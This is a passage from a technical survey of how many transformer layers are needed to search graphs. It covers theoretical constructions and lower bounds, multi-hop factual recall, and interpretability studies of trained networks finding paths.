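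Two layers are therefore enough for the star, but undirected edges complicate this. Every vertex is then connected to every other through the centre, so connectivity alone does not show which branch to take. The network would have to ignore the edges at vertex 5 and determine which of 11 and 7 is still connected to 9.

Ye and colleagues also proved a matching limit. For every network of this design with $L$ layers and nonnegative weights, there is a graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ that it gets wrong. The proof has two cases. If the network somewhere treats two unconnected vertices as connected, then some graph triggers this mistake and also contains a path of length $3^L + 1$. If the network never makes this mistake, then each layer can at most triple the distance information travels.

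The proof assumes nonnegative weights, so it does not cover ordinary transformers, which have weights of both signs and can subtract one quantity from another. In the experiments, networks trained without this restriction also stopped at $3^L$.

The method does not require the width to double. Ye and colleagues append each layer's output to the vectors because this design is easier to analyze. If each layer instead added its output, as an ordinary transformer does, identity weights would still triple the reach with a width of only $n$.

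Precision is a bigger problem, because the theorem treats numbers as exact. Each layer divides by $n$, so after $L$ layers the term that reaches farthest, $A^{3^L}$, has a factor of $n^{-(3^L-1)/2}$. On a graph of 100 vertices with four layers, that factor is $10^{-80}$, far too small for standard 32-bit numbers. A practical version would have to scale the entries back up along the way.

### Choosing the next move

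The constructions so far determine whether a path exists or where a chain ends. Ma and Sojoudi built a network for directed graphs that picks the next vertex, given an ordinary edge list. With $k \ge 3$ layers, it has a lookahead of $1 + 2^{k-3}$.

The first layer copies the edges as usual and also brings the goal to every position. In the second layer, the position for an edge $u \to v$ collects the vertices within one hop of $u$ and, separately, those within one hop of $v$. Each of the next $k-3$ layers doubles the radius of both sets by looking up the edges that leave any vertex in a set and adding the sets stored at those edges' positions.

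The last layer finds the children of the current vertex, checks which of their sets contain the goal, and excludes vertices that the path has already visited. If several children qualify, the network takes the first in a fixed order. That child may not be the closest to the goal, because the sets record only that a vertex is within reach, not how far away it is. If no child qualifies, the network falls back on ordinary depth-first search and keeps looking in later forward passes.

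The star needs a lookahead of 8. Five layers give a lookahead of 5 and six give 9, so this network needs six. It takes two more layers than pointer doubling because it gathers neighbours in one extra layer and combines the results in another.

The network uses two to four attention heads per layer and no extra tokens. Its vectors hold 19 numbers per vertex plus five more, so a graph of 1,024 vertices needs a width of 19,461, which is within the range of today's large models. As in most of the other constructions, every position must be able to attend to every other.

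The required precision also grows with the number of layers, which the summary of the result omits. The theorem gives the precision as about $\log N$ bits for $N$ vertices, times a constant that may depend on $k$. That constant is of order $2^{k-3}$, so it doubles with every layer. It doubles because the sets are stored as counts of paths, and each doubling of the reach multiplies these counts together. For 1,024 vertices and 13 layers, the bound in the proof allows numbers of about 21,500 bits.

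The network has no feedforward part to cut the counts back down. Adding a feedforward step that replaces each count $c$ with $c - \max(0, c-1)$ would fix this, because it leaves 0 at 0 and turns every larger count into 1. The numbers would then need only about 20 bits, and a network of 13 layers could look ahead across any directed graph of 1,024 vertices.

### Narrow vectors on undirected graphs

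Every network for general graphs described so far stores the whole reachability matrix. This is unnecessary on undirected graphs because two vertices joined by an edge always belong to the same *connected component*, the set of all vertices that can reach one another. An algorithm can therefore merge them into one vertex and continue with a smaller graph.

Sanford and colleagues adapted such algorithms to transformers without designing a network for each. They used *massively parallel computation* (MPC), a model of data-centre systems such as MapReduce. MPC splits the input across many machines, each of which can store only a small part of it. In every round, each machine can do any computation on the data it holds, then exchanges messages with the others, sending and receiving no more than its memory can hold.

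A transformer with $R+1$ layers can provably imitate any algorithm that takes $R$ rounds of local computation and message passing. The functions that produce queries, keys and values do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages. A position that should receive several messages gets their average instead, so the construction places several copies of each message at scattered places in the vector. Some copies collide with other messages, but enough survive for the receiving position to recover the originals.

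These copies make the vectors wide. If each machine holds $s$ words, the width is of order $s^4 \log N$. Once $s$ reaches $N^{1/4}$, the vectors are as wide as the input is long, and the result says nothing useful. Below that it works well, because the machines in fast connectivity algorithms can be very small. The best known of these take about $\log D + \log\log n$ rounds, where $D$ is the diameter, according to *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026). (The second term is tiny, about 5 for a trillion vertices, and it drops out if the machines together have somewhat more memory than the input needs.)

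Sanford and colleagues conclude that a number of layers proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, is enough to find the connected components of any undirected graph. The width can be as small as $N^\epsilon$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, with about $\log\log N$ heads and no extra tokens. They do not give the constant in front of $\log D$, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many layers a particular graph needs. The bound also helps only when the diameter is small, because in the worst case $\log D$ is of order $\log n$, as *Fixed-Threshold Peeling in Sublinear MPC* (2026) points out.

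### Why the numbers differ so much

The table shows how far each construction reaches with 40 layers and what it needs to handle any graph with 1,024 vertices, where a path can have up to 1,023 hops.

| Construction | What it finds | Reach with 40 layers | Layers for 1,024 vertices | Cost at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues, k-hop | end of a single chain | $2^{38}$ hops, about 275 billion | 12 | one head, constant width |
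| *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* | whether a path exists | 1,024 vertices (2,048 before rounding) | 38 | constant width, 1.07 billion padding tokens |
| Ye and colleagues | all connected pairs, undirected | diameter $3^{40}$, about $10^{19}$ | 7 | one head, width 262,144, exact numbers |
| Ma and Sojoudi | next move, directed | lookahead $2^{37}+1$, about 137 billion | 13 | two to four heads, width 19,461, up to 21,500 bits per number |
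| Sanford and colleagues, components | connected components, undirected | exponential in depth, no exact figure | no exact figure | width $N^\epsilon$, about $\log\log N$ heads |

Part of the gap comes from how much each added layer extends the reach. One more layer triples the reach in the network of Ye and colleagues and doubles it in the k-hop network and in Ma and Sojoudi's. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* needs two layers to double the reach, so each layer multiplies it by only about 1.4. Over 40 layers, the difference in growth rate puts this network behind the tripling one by a factor of about $10^{13}$. Its 18 layers of overhead reduce its reach by a further factor of about 500.

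The overhead comes from stricter limits on what a layer can do. Sanford and colleagues let each position apply any function, and a different one at each position, so the arithmetic on position numbers adds no overhead. The network with the padding tokens has to do that arithmetic with ordinary layers, using one set of weights for all graph sizes. Ye and colleagues avoid the arithmetic by giving their network the adjacency matrix as input, one row per vertex.

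The remaining difference is where the networks do the $n^3$ multiplications. A network with $n$ positions and a width of at least $n$ does them inside attention, which compares every pair of positions across the whole width. A network of constant width can combine only a few entries at each position, so it needs a separate position for each product, which is why it needs a billion tokens. The k-hop network needs few resources of any kind because a chain has only one path to follow, so it never has to store a set of reachable nodes.

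The reach with 40 layers is mostly of theoretical interest, since no prompt could describe a graph with 137 billion hops. For graphs that fit in a prompt, 7 to 13 layers are enough if the network is wide enough, and large language models have several times as many.

### Is logarithmic depth the best possible?

In all of these constructions, the number of layers grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. There is good reason to think that it must grow at least this fast in any network of moderate width, though the argument rests on an unproven conjecture.

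A small part of a graph isn't enough to tell whether the graph is one cycle of $N$ vertices or two separate cycles of $N/2$ vertices, because every vertex has exactly two neighbours in both cases. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, the simplest parallel algorithm for telling them apart spreads information one edge per round and takes a number of rounds proportional to the diameter. Merging and doubling reduce this to about $\log N$ rounds. The *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* is that every algorithm needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$ if each machine's memory is at most $N^\delta$ for some $\delta$ below 1 and the number of machines grows no faster than a power of $N$.

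Sanford and colleagues connected this to transformers by reversing their simulation, so that parallel machines simulate a transformer. One machine per token computes the queries, keys and values, and one machine per pair of tokens multiplies a query by a key. Other machines, arranged in trees, distribute the inputs and add up the results. Each layer takes a constant number of rounds, so a transformer that decided connectivity in far fewer than $\log N$ layers would give a parallel algorithm that contradicts the conjecture.

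If the conjecture holds, deciding connectivity on graphs of diameter $D$ takes a number of layers at least proportional to $\log D$. This bound assumes that the width times the number of heads stays below $D^{1-\epsilon}$ and that $D$ is not tiny compared with the input. It still holds if the network gets extra blank tokens, as long as their number grows no faster than a power of the input length. The padding in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* therefore does not bring the number of layers below this bound.

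The same is true of the k-hop task. To prove it, Sanford and colleagues turn the graph into text. Each edge becomes a group of nine tokens arranged so that two hops move one step around a cycle, and the list of edges repeats $k/2$ times so that there is always an earlier copy to jump to. On a graph with $k$ vertices, $k$ hops therefore move $k/2$ steps, which leads back to the starting vertex if there are two cycles and to the opposite side if there is only one. A network that could follow $k$ hops in far fewer than $\log k$ layers could therefore distinguish the two cases. The repetition makes the text about $k^2$ tokens long, so the proof covers only $k$ up to about the square root of the input length.

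The argument limits only the rate of growth, so the reach could still double, triple or grow 100-fold with each layer. It also does not apply to networks with vectors wider than the diameter, including those of Ye and colleagues and of Ma and Sojoudi. Ye and colleagues have their own limit of $3^L$ for nonnegative weights. For a network as wide as Ma and Sojoudi's, the conjecture does not rule out a longer lookahead with the same number of layers.

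The limit on networks with a fixed number of layers, from the previous section, covers more widths than the cycle conjecture. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, it holds even if the width grows as any power of the input length. Unlike the conjecture, though, it doesn't rule out depth that grows more slowly than the logarithm.

### Does the conjecture still stand?

The conjecture was still open in October 2026, when both *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* and *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) described it as widely believed and derived lower bounds from it. Its status is worth checking, because AI systems have recently settled many old questions in complexity theory. Fortnow's blog post *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems in a single night.

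One of those results is closely related to the conjecture. According to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025), the conjecture is equivalent to the statement that some problem in *logarithmic space* takes at least about $\log n$ rounds on parallel machines with small memories. Logarithmic space is the class of problems that a computer can solve with only enough working memory for a few pointers into its input. OpenAI's manuscript shows that every problem that algorithms with so little memory can solve using random choices, they can also solve without them. This neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, but it means that a refutation would now speed up all the randomized algorithms of this kind as well.

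A proof may be a long way off. With enough machines, a single round can evaluate about $\log_2 n$ layers of a circuit made of simple gates. Showing that a problem needs more than a constant number of rounds would therefore require showing that no circuit of logarithmic depth solves it, and mathematicians have few tools for this.

A refutation, on the other hand, could lead to shallower transformers for connectivity. Sanford and colleagues can turn any parallel algorithm into a network with one more layer than the algorithm has rounds, so an algorithm that solved connectivity in fewer rounds would give a shallower network, provided that the algorithm worked on machines with less than $N^{1/4}$ words of memory.

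## When the graph is not written in the prompt

The doubling constructions in the previous section store partial results for vertices in the middle of the path, such as 12 on the star, before the search from the goal reaches them. When the prompt does not list the graph, the network has no positions that stand for these vertices and no obvious place to begin a search from the middle.

Outside of test problems, the graph is usually not written in the prompt. A question may depend on a chain of facts that the network learned in training. In a game or puzzle, the prompt may give only the current state, and the rules generate all the others.

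### One fact per layer

The question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" names Jennifer and two relations, but not her instructor, Robert. Researchers call someone like Robert a *bridge entity*, where an entity is anything that facts are about. The network has to find Robert in its weights before it can look up his teacher.

A simple way to do this is to use the feedforward part of each layer as a table of facts. If the vector at some position holds "Jennifer" and "instructor", the feedforward part adds "Robert", and the next layer looks up "Robert" and "teacher". *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that for $N$ people and $R$ relations, a network with $k$ layers can answer every $k$-hop question if the feedforward part of each layer has a number of neurons proportional to $NR$, the number of facts. The vectors can stay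 narrow. The search still takes one step per layer, but the edges are stored in the weights instead of the prompt.

Each layer can look up facts only in its own weights. A question may need any fact at any hop, so every layer needs its own copy of the whole table. An edge list in the prompt doesn't need to be copied this way, because attention can read it from every layer.

### Joining relations before finding the person

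Suppose the question asks for the boss of the mentor of the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer. Doubling would join the last two hops, "boss of the mentor of", at the same time as the first two. But the network would not yet have found the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, so it would have to work out the boss of the mentor of everyone, which gives a table with one entry per person.

For $N$ people, such a table takes about $N \log_2 N$ bits, or about 4,500 bits for 500 people. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector has 12,288 bits, so the table would fit in principle. The layer would still have to do 500 lookups at once to join two tables. For a million people, one table takes about 20 million bits, enough to fill more than 1,600 of these vectors.

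When the prompt lists the graph, the model needs the same table but spreads it across token positions. Each of the star's 16 edge positions holds one entry, and attention does the 16 lookups in parallel. The question about Jennifer has only a few tokens, and none of them represents Robert or anyone else in the middle of the chain.

Doubling works without a list if there are very few entities. Suppose there are five people and each relation only shuffles them. A chain of relations, however long, is then also a single shuffle, one of at most 120. The token for each relation can hold its shuffle, and each layer can combine neighbouring shuffles, so $k$ hops take about $\log_2 k$ layers.

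A network could also learn the combined relations during training. Twenty relations make 160,000 sequences of four. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a network that stores the answers to all of these in the vector for the person at the start, then discards the branches that do not match the question. With 500 people, the answers take about 1.4 million bits per person, over a hundred times what a vector in GPT-2 small can hold. They also prove that a network that writes out no intermediate steps needs either large weights or wide vectors for multi-hop recall. That bound does not depend on the number of layers, so it does not rule out a shallow network with enough storage.

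If the model writes out the steps, one layer is enough for a chain of any length. Once it has written "Robert" as a token, the next forward pass starts from Robert's own vector, which can contain the facts about him.

### Ten times the data for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao and colleagues invented 500 people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person through 20 relations to random people in the tier above. They then trained networks with GPT-2 small's layout from scratch on all the individual facts, together with multi-hop questions and their final answers. Because the links are random, names give no hint of the answers. They tested the networks on 3,000 unseen questions, all starting from someone in the bottom tier.

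The networks learned to answer questions of two, three and four hops, but they needed far more training questions for longer chains. The table gives the smallest number of training questions tested that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions | Total with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | not needed |
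| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 72,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 232,000 |

Three hops took 10 times the two-hop budget, and four hops took 100 times. With half the four-hop budget, accuracy was 6%, and with all of it, 100%. Even with the full budget, the network had seen only one in eight of the possible questions, so it had learned to combine facts, not just memorize answers. On a smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the multiples were 5 and 20, and they did not shrink for networks of up to 770 million parameters.

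The amount of training data needed seems to depend on the number of different relation sequences. With only one relation allowed for each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from as much data as two-hop questions need. It may have learned the two fixed hops as a single relation, since that takes just one small lookup table.

A *curriculum* starts training with two-hop questions and adds longer ones in stages. This cut the budget for three-hop questions to 2 times the two-hop budget, and the budget for four-hop questions to 5 times. Those multiples exclude the easier questions the network also trained on, but the last column of the table includes them. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little.

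The researchers trained probes on the model that had learned four hops. At the last position before the answer, the probes could identify every person in the chain. The researchers then used *activation patching*, a swap test similar to the one on Brinkmann's network. They swapped in a vector from a question whose chain differed in only one person and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first person had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people in later layers. So the network followed the chain in order, as in one-step-per-layer search.

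In a preliminary experiment on the smaller dataset, shallower networks also had trouble with longer chains when given the amount of training that had been enough for 12 layers.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A network needed one more layer than the number of hops to get above 90%. Three chain lengths are too few to distinguish linear growth from slower growth, so the patching result is better evidence.

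### A depth bound that allows a million hops per layer

Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why depth must grow with the number of hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ the number of hops, $p$ the number of bits per number, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The theorem assumes that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, that there are at least $k+2$ entities, and that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question, though they may depend on the relations. The researchers argue that the last assumption is reasonable because they see no obvious way for attention that depends on the person to help. They leave open whether the theorem holds without it.

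The proof models the network's computation as communication from Alice, who has the relations, to Bob, who has the person. The question names the relations first and the person last, so the vectors at the relation tokens cannot depend on the person. Bob can compute the answer if Alice sends him what the attention heads bring from her tokens to his. He has four tokens, so she sends $4LH$ vectors of $pd$ bits each, or $4LpdH$ bits in total. She can prepare this message without knowing the person, so it has to contain everything about the combined relation that Bob could need.

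To finish the proof, we need relations whose combinations take many bits to describe, and two relations are enough. The first moves everyone one place around a circle. The second removes whoever is at one particular spot and leaves everyone else in place. We can tell when the second relation was applied from who is missing at the end, so different sequences give different results as long as the second relation never comes twice in a row. There are at least $(3/2)^k$ such sequences, and telling them apart takes more than $k/2$ bits. So $4LpdH$ must be at least $k/2$, which proves the theorem.

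With GPT-2 small's 12 heads, width of 768 and 16 bits per number, the denominator is

$$8 \times 16 \times 768 \times 12 = 1{,}179{,}648.$$

For four hops, the theorem's lower bound is 0.0000034 layers. The bound stays at or below one layer until the chain has more than a million hops, and GPT-2 small accepts only 1,024 tokens.

A sharper version would not change this much. Alice could add up the heads' contributions to each token and send only the sum, which removes $H$ from the formula, but the formula would still allow one layer to cover 98,304 hops. Other relations would not help either, because she never has to send more than the table for the combined relation. That table takes about 4,500 bits for 500 people, and a single layer can carry 49,152. The theorem limits a network of fixed size as the number of hops and entities grows without bound, but it does not explain why networks with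 only 250 people to remember needed five layers for four hops.

### Facts in the wrong layer

A better explanation is which layers store the facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Shallow layers find John Lennon, and deeper layers then have to find Yoko Ono. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored only in the shallow layers, the model can't use it, because those layers have already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

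The experiment used 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The networks trained on every fact, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. Each test question combined two of those facts. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely. An ordinary eight-layer one often found the bridge entity that links the two facts but never got the answer, however long it trained, because training had not led it to store those facts in its deeper layers too.

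A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, did learn to combine them. Four layers run twice do as much computation as the eight-layer network, but the looped network can use the same stored copy of each fact for both hops. Learning took about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four. Running the layers more times than in training let the network follow more hops than it had trained on, until too many loops began to make its answers worse.

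Other experiments fit this account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models fail when the fact for the second hop falls outside the training distribution, even though they can recall both facts separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. The pretraining facts may have been present in more layers, though the experiment did not test that.

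### Answers that appear before the steps

Large language models learn from real text, in which facts are not random, and their layers are less orderly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions about real facts. They analyzed questions for which a model had correctly answered both the full question and each fact in the chain separately. They used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one layer into another prompt that gets the model to describe what the vector represents, and recorded the first layer at which each entity in the chain came up.

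On four-hop questions, the final answer often appeared in Llama 3 at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call *layer-order inversion*. If the model solved each hop in turn, the bridge entity should appear first. The answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the token for the starting entity at layer 5.6. At the last token, the entities appeared in reverse order, from the answer to the first bridge entity at layer 19. Among questions where both entities could be read, the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

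They suggest that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, some of them prompted by the words at the end of the question, and that attention in later layers then picks out the answer. On this view, the hop-by-hop order that others have found is the most common route, but not the only one.

The evidence for this result is limited. On average, the inversion appears only in Llama 3 and only at four hops. GPT-J showed no average inversion at four hops, though it answered only 42 of those questions correctly. Patchscopes can also produce common countries and cities from shallow layers by chance. When the researchers filtered out the least relevant outputs, Llama 3's gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

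An answer that is readable early may also have little effect on the output. In GPT-J, disturbing the shallow layers at the last few tokens hurt the answer more than disturbing them at the starting entity. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the starting entity mattered much more.

The finding does not contradict the experiments on invented people, where the links were random and a model had no basis for guessing. With real facts, a model can guess from the question alone, because a question about the continent of someone's birthplace has only a handful of possible answers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions with such shortcuts.

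The same survey also reports evidence for hop-by-hop lookup. When Biran and colleagues copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, some wrong answers became right, which suggests that the model had found the first bridge entity too late to use it. Large models probably use both processes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found no sign of later layers combining partial results on multi-hop questions, but that work averaged over all the answer's tokens, which could hide such an effect.

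### How many hops current models manage

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compares stored facts with facts listed in the prompt. The researchers built chains of up to six real facts, such as the birth year of a film's director, and gave them to open-weight models with reasoning switched off. In one condition, the model had to recall the facts, and the researchers kept only chains whose facts it could recall one by one. In the other, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains.

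With the facts in the prompt, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. From memory, the models answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and no more than 12% of those with four or more hops. Long chains were still hard with the facts in the prompt, and the accuracy of Kimi, a Chinese model, fell from 81% at four hops to 29% at six. Models did best when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and their memory. They then answered between 36% and 71% of six-hop questions correctly.

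Models pretrained on ordinary text have difficulty with even two hops over listed facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models just after pretraining on questions that require following one link in the prompt and then reading a birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage, and smaller models scored close to guessing.

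The strongest closed models do better at recall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro can answer about 60% of two-hop questions and a third of three-hop ones without written reasoning, if meaningless filler tokens follow the question. Its accuracy at four hops is near chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, answers some questions of four or five hops with reasoning switched off, though it becomes unreliable when the chain includes rarer facts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol can handle two or three hops.

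Astra's looped design, reported by Fortune (2026), may be part of the reason. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the model's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. If so, the loop would help mainly by making every stored fact available at every hop, as in the experiments of Kohli and colleagues, rather than by adding many more steps. Astra also differs from earlier models in other ways, such as its training, which may also contribute.

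### Games and puzzles

A question about Jennifer at least says which relations to follow. In a game or puzzle, the network has to choose among them. Suppose that each state allows three moves, that no two sequences of moves lead to the same state, and that the right first move shows itself only after ten moves. The number of states to examine at that point is

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049,$$

and with all the earlier states it is 88,573. The prompt lists one of them.

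Four doublings would cover ten moves, so depth is not the obstacle here. But doubling needs a position to hold the partial search from every state, and the prompt does not provide the tens of thousands of positions required. Ma and Sojoudi's network would need a position for each of the 88,572 moves and a width of about 1.7 million. One more layer would double its lookahead from ten moves to twenty, but there are 3.5 billion states after twenty moves.

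This is why the logarithmic bounds for listed graphs don't carry over. Under those bounds, a few layers are enough if the network's size can grow as some power of the number of vertices. A prompt that lists the graph mentions every vertex, so this size is also a power of the prompt's length. But a puzzle's rules and starting state may take only a few dozen tokens, while the number of states grows exponentially with the lookahead. A network large enough for the bounds to apply would be impossibly large compared with its prompt.

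The network would also have to work out what each state is, and a state ten moves ahead depends on all ten moves. Combining moves before the state is known raises the same problem as combining "boss of" and "mentor of". Sometimes the rules have enough structure to help. For example, any sequence of turns of a Rubik's cube rearranges the same 48 stickers, so 48 numbers describe the sequence's effect, even though the cube has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ states. A network could use doubling to find where a given sequence leads, but finding the right sequence would still mean comparing a huge number of them.

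Searching from both ends helps more. If the goal is one specific state and the moves are reversible, the network can search five moves forward from the start and five backward from the goal. That leaves 243 states on each side, 486 in total, and the network only has to find a state that appears on both sides. This works less well in games like chess, which have an enormous number of winning positions.

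For some puzzles, theorists have proved that no general shortcut exists. One is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Deciding whether a level has a solution is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length. So no single recipe can produce, for every board size, a circuit of reasonable size that decides this in depth proportional to a fixed power of the logarithm of the board size. Circuits of that size and depth can decide reachability in any listed graph. The proof does not rule out circuits designed separately for each board size, but theorists do not expect those to work either.

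Looking ahead is harder still in a two-player game. Joining two stretches of path shows that a player can get from one state to another, but the opponent picks every other move and may leave that path. The network therefore has to find which states a player can force the game into. Theorists expect that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem, even when the prompt lists the whole game. The planning under uncertainty that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention belongs to the same class of problems.

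One-step-per-layer search has the same growth in the number of states, with 59,049 in its frontier by the tenth move. The frontier stays small only if the network drops branches. A network that kept a single continuation at each step could look ten moves ahead in about ten layers with very little width, but it would miss the right move whenever it dropped the wrong branch.

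## What trained transformers learn when the graph is in the prompt

When the prompt lists every edge, a network can in principle double its reach with each layer, but training may not find that method. The network could instead learn to follow one edge per layer, or learn a shortcut that gives the right answer on most training graphs without any search. Several groups have trained networks on many distances at once and then examined them. Some of these networks expand their search one layer at a time, as people often say trained transformers do, but others do not.

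### Chains of up to sixteen hops

Sanford and colleagues trained networks on the k-hop task, in which each hop goes from a letter to its latest earlier occurrence, then to the letter after that occurrence. Each prompt had 100 tokens, consisting of the number $k$ followed by a random string over four letters in which no letter came twice in a row. They drew $k$ between 0 and 16 for every example. The networks had GPT-2's architecture with two to six layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 128, and each trained on 3.2 million examples.

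Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could learn. Two layers solved a single hop but had an error rate of at least 10% on anything longer. Three layers kept the error below 1% for one and two hops, but it rose quickly for longer chains. Six layers did well on chains of up to 16 hops, the longest in the training data, but would have reached only five if each added layer had added one hop.

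The attention patterns also fit doubling. To extend its reach from four hops to eight, a position has to attend to the position four hops back and copy the four-hop pointer stored there, so each jump in a doubling network is half as long as the reach it produces. The table compares these jumps with the attention heads that Sanford and colleagues identified in a trained six-layer network solving a 16-hop example.

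| Layer | Jump in a doubling network | Jump in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to the previous token | to the previous token |
| 2 | 1 hop | 1 hop |
| 3 | 1 hop | 1 hop |
| 4 | 2 hops | 2 hops |
| 5 | 4 hops | 3 hops |
| 6 | 8 hops | 8 hops |

Sanford and colleagues list the jumps in their construction as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for layers 2 to 6, but each jump must come one layer later, because a position cannot attend 16 hops back before it knows where that is. Their listing makes the trained network look less similar to the construction than it is. The one real difference is in layer 5, where a jump of three plus a four-hop pointer reaches only seven hops, so another of that layer's heads presumably made the jump of four.

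They also measured how well each head matched each jump length, averaged over ten examples. A four-layer network solving four hops used jumps of 1, 1 and 2 in layers 2 to 4, as doubling requires. On 16 hops, the same network showed no clear pattern after layer 2 and got 61% of the letters wrong, compared with 75% for uniform guessing. In the six-layer network, one head in the last layer jumped one, three, five or seven hops depending on the chain length $k$ given in the prompt.

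This evidence is good but indirect, because Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns without testing what happens when the patterns change. Their networks were also wider than the prompt was long, and with only four letters, a hop goes back three positions on average. Both make the task easier to solve by other methods. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, though in the two-layer network it added about 1.2 million parameters, while the extra layer added 200,000.

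Mixing short and long chains probably mattered too. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a standard transformer learned to apply a function four times when its training data also included one and two applications, but failed when it was trained only on four.

### Training data without shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues trained networks on directed graphs without cycles, where the network has to choose between branches as well as handle distance, the only difficulty on a chain. The prompt and the task had the same form as in the star example. A prompt of 128 tokens could hold graphs of up to 41 vertices. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to every other. It trained on 883 million examples, none of which appeared in the test set.

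Saparov and colleagues describe the network's hidden dimension as 16, but its vectors must have been wider, because they gave every vertex name and each of the 128 possible positions its own entry. The 16 dimensions are probably extra working space.

Random graphs were poor training data because few of them need much lookahead. A network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which its data occasionally contained. A network trained only on star graphs did reasonably well on more complicated graphs built to require long lookahead, but less well on random graphs.

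Their solution is the *balanced distribution*. To generate an example, they first choose the lookahead $L$, with every value equally likely. They build a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal, then add one or more other branches from the start, each with $L$ or $L+1$ edges. Since the wrong branches are at least as long as the right one, the network cannot rule them out early.

These graphs would still have a giveaway, because the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one. So Saparov and colleagues also add a chain that leads into the start, and then extra vertices with up to three edges in and three out. The extra vertices tend to attach to vertices that already have many edges, so a few vertices become well connected. Finally, the researchers shuffle the vertex names.

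The largest lookahead that fits is 20, because two branches of 20 edges use all 41 vertices. That leaves no room for the extra chain or vertices, so the hardest graphs are two-branch stars like the running example, but with 20 edges per branch instead of 8.

The network trained on balanced data was nearly perfect on random graphs, stars and balanced graphs at every lookahead up to 20. It cannot have followed just one edge per layer from a single position, because on a star with branches of 20 edges the right first move is 19 hops back from the goal, and that method covers only five hops in six layers. Searching from the start and the goal at the same time would cover about ten. The mix of climbing and merging in Brinkmann's network reaches at most nine hops with six layers. Full doubling reaches 31, which would be enough.

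### How the network merges paths

To find out what the network had learned, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that does not require guessing the algorithm in advance. It reconstructs a *computation graph* for one input at a time, showing which positions passed information to which others and why:

1. Run the network on the input and record all the attention weights.
2. In the last layer, change each weight with which the last position reads another position, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than 0.4, mark the weight as important. The large value is necessary because a head sometimes attends to every position except one, and the exception carries the information.
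3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and also mark any weight that noticeably changes an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, find out what it depends on. Replace a vertex name in the prompt with an unused one, or blank out the code for a position, and check whether the match between query and key changes.
5. Link the important weights together, starting from layer 1. Keep a link only if earlier links have already brought the information it depends on to the two positions involved, and only if it leads to the output.

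They applied this to 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 for each lookahead, and found an algorithm they call *path merging*. Each vertex's position stores the set of vertices that the vertex can reach, or the set that can reach it. In each layer, the position reads from the position of a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. All positions do this at once, whether or not their vertices are on the way to the goal.

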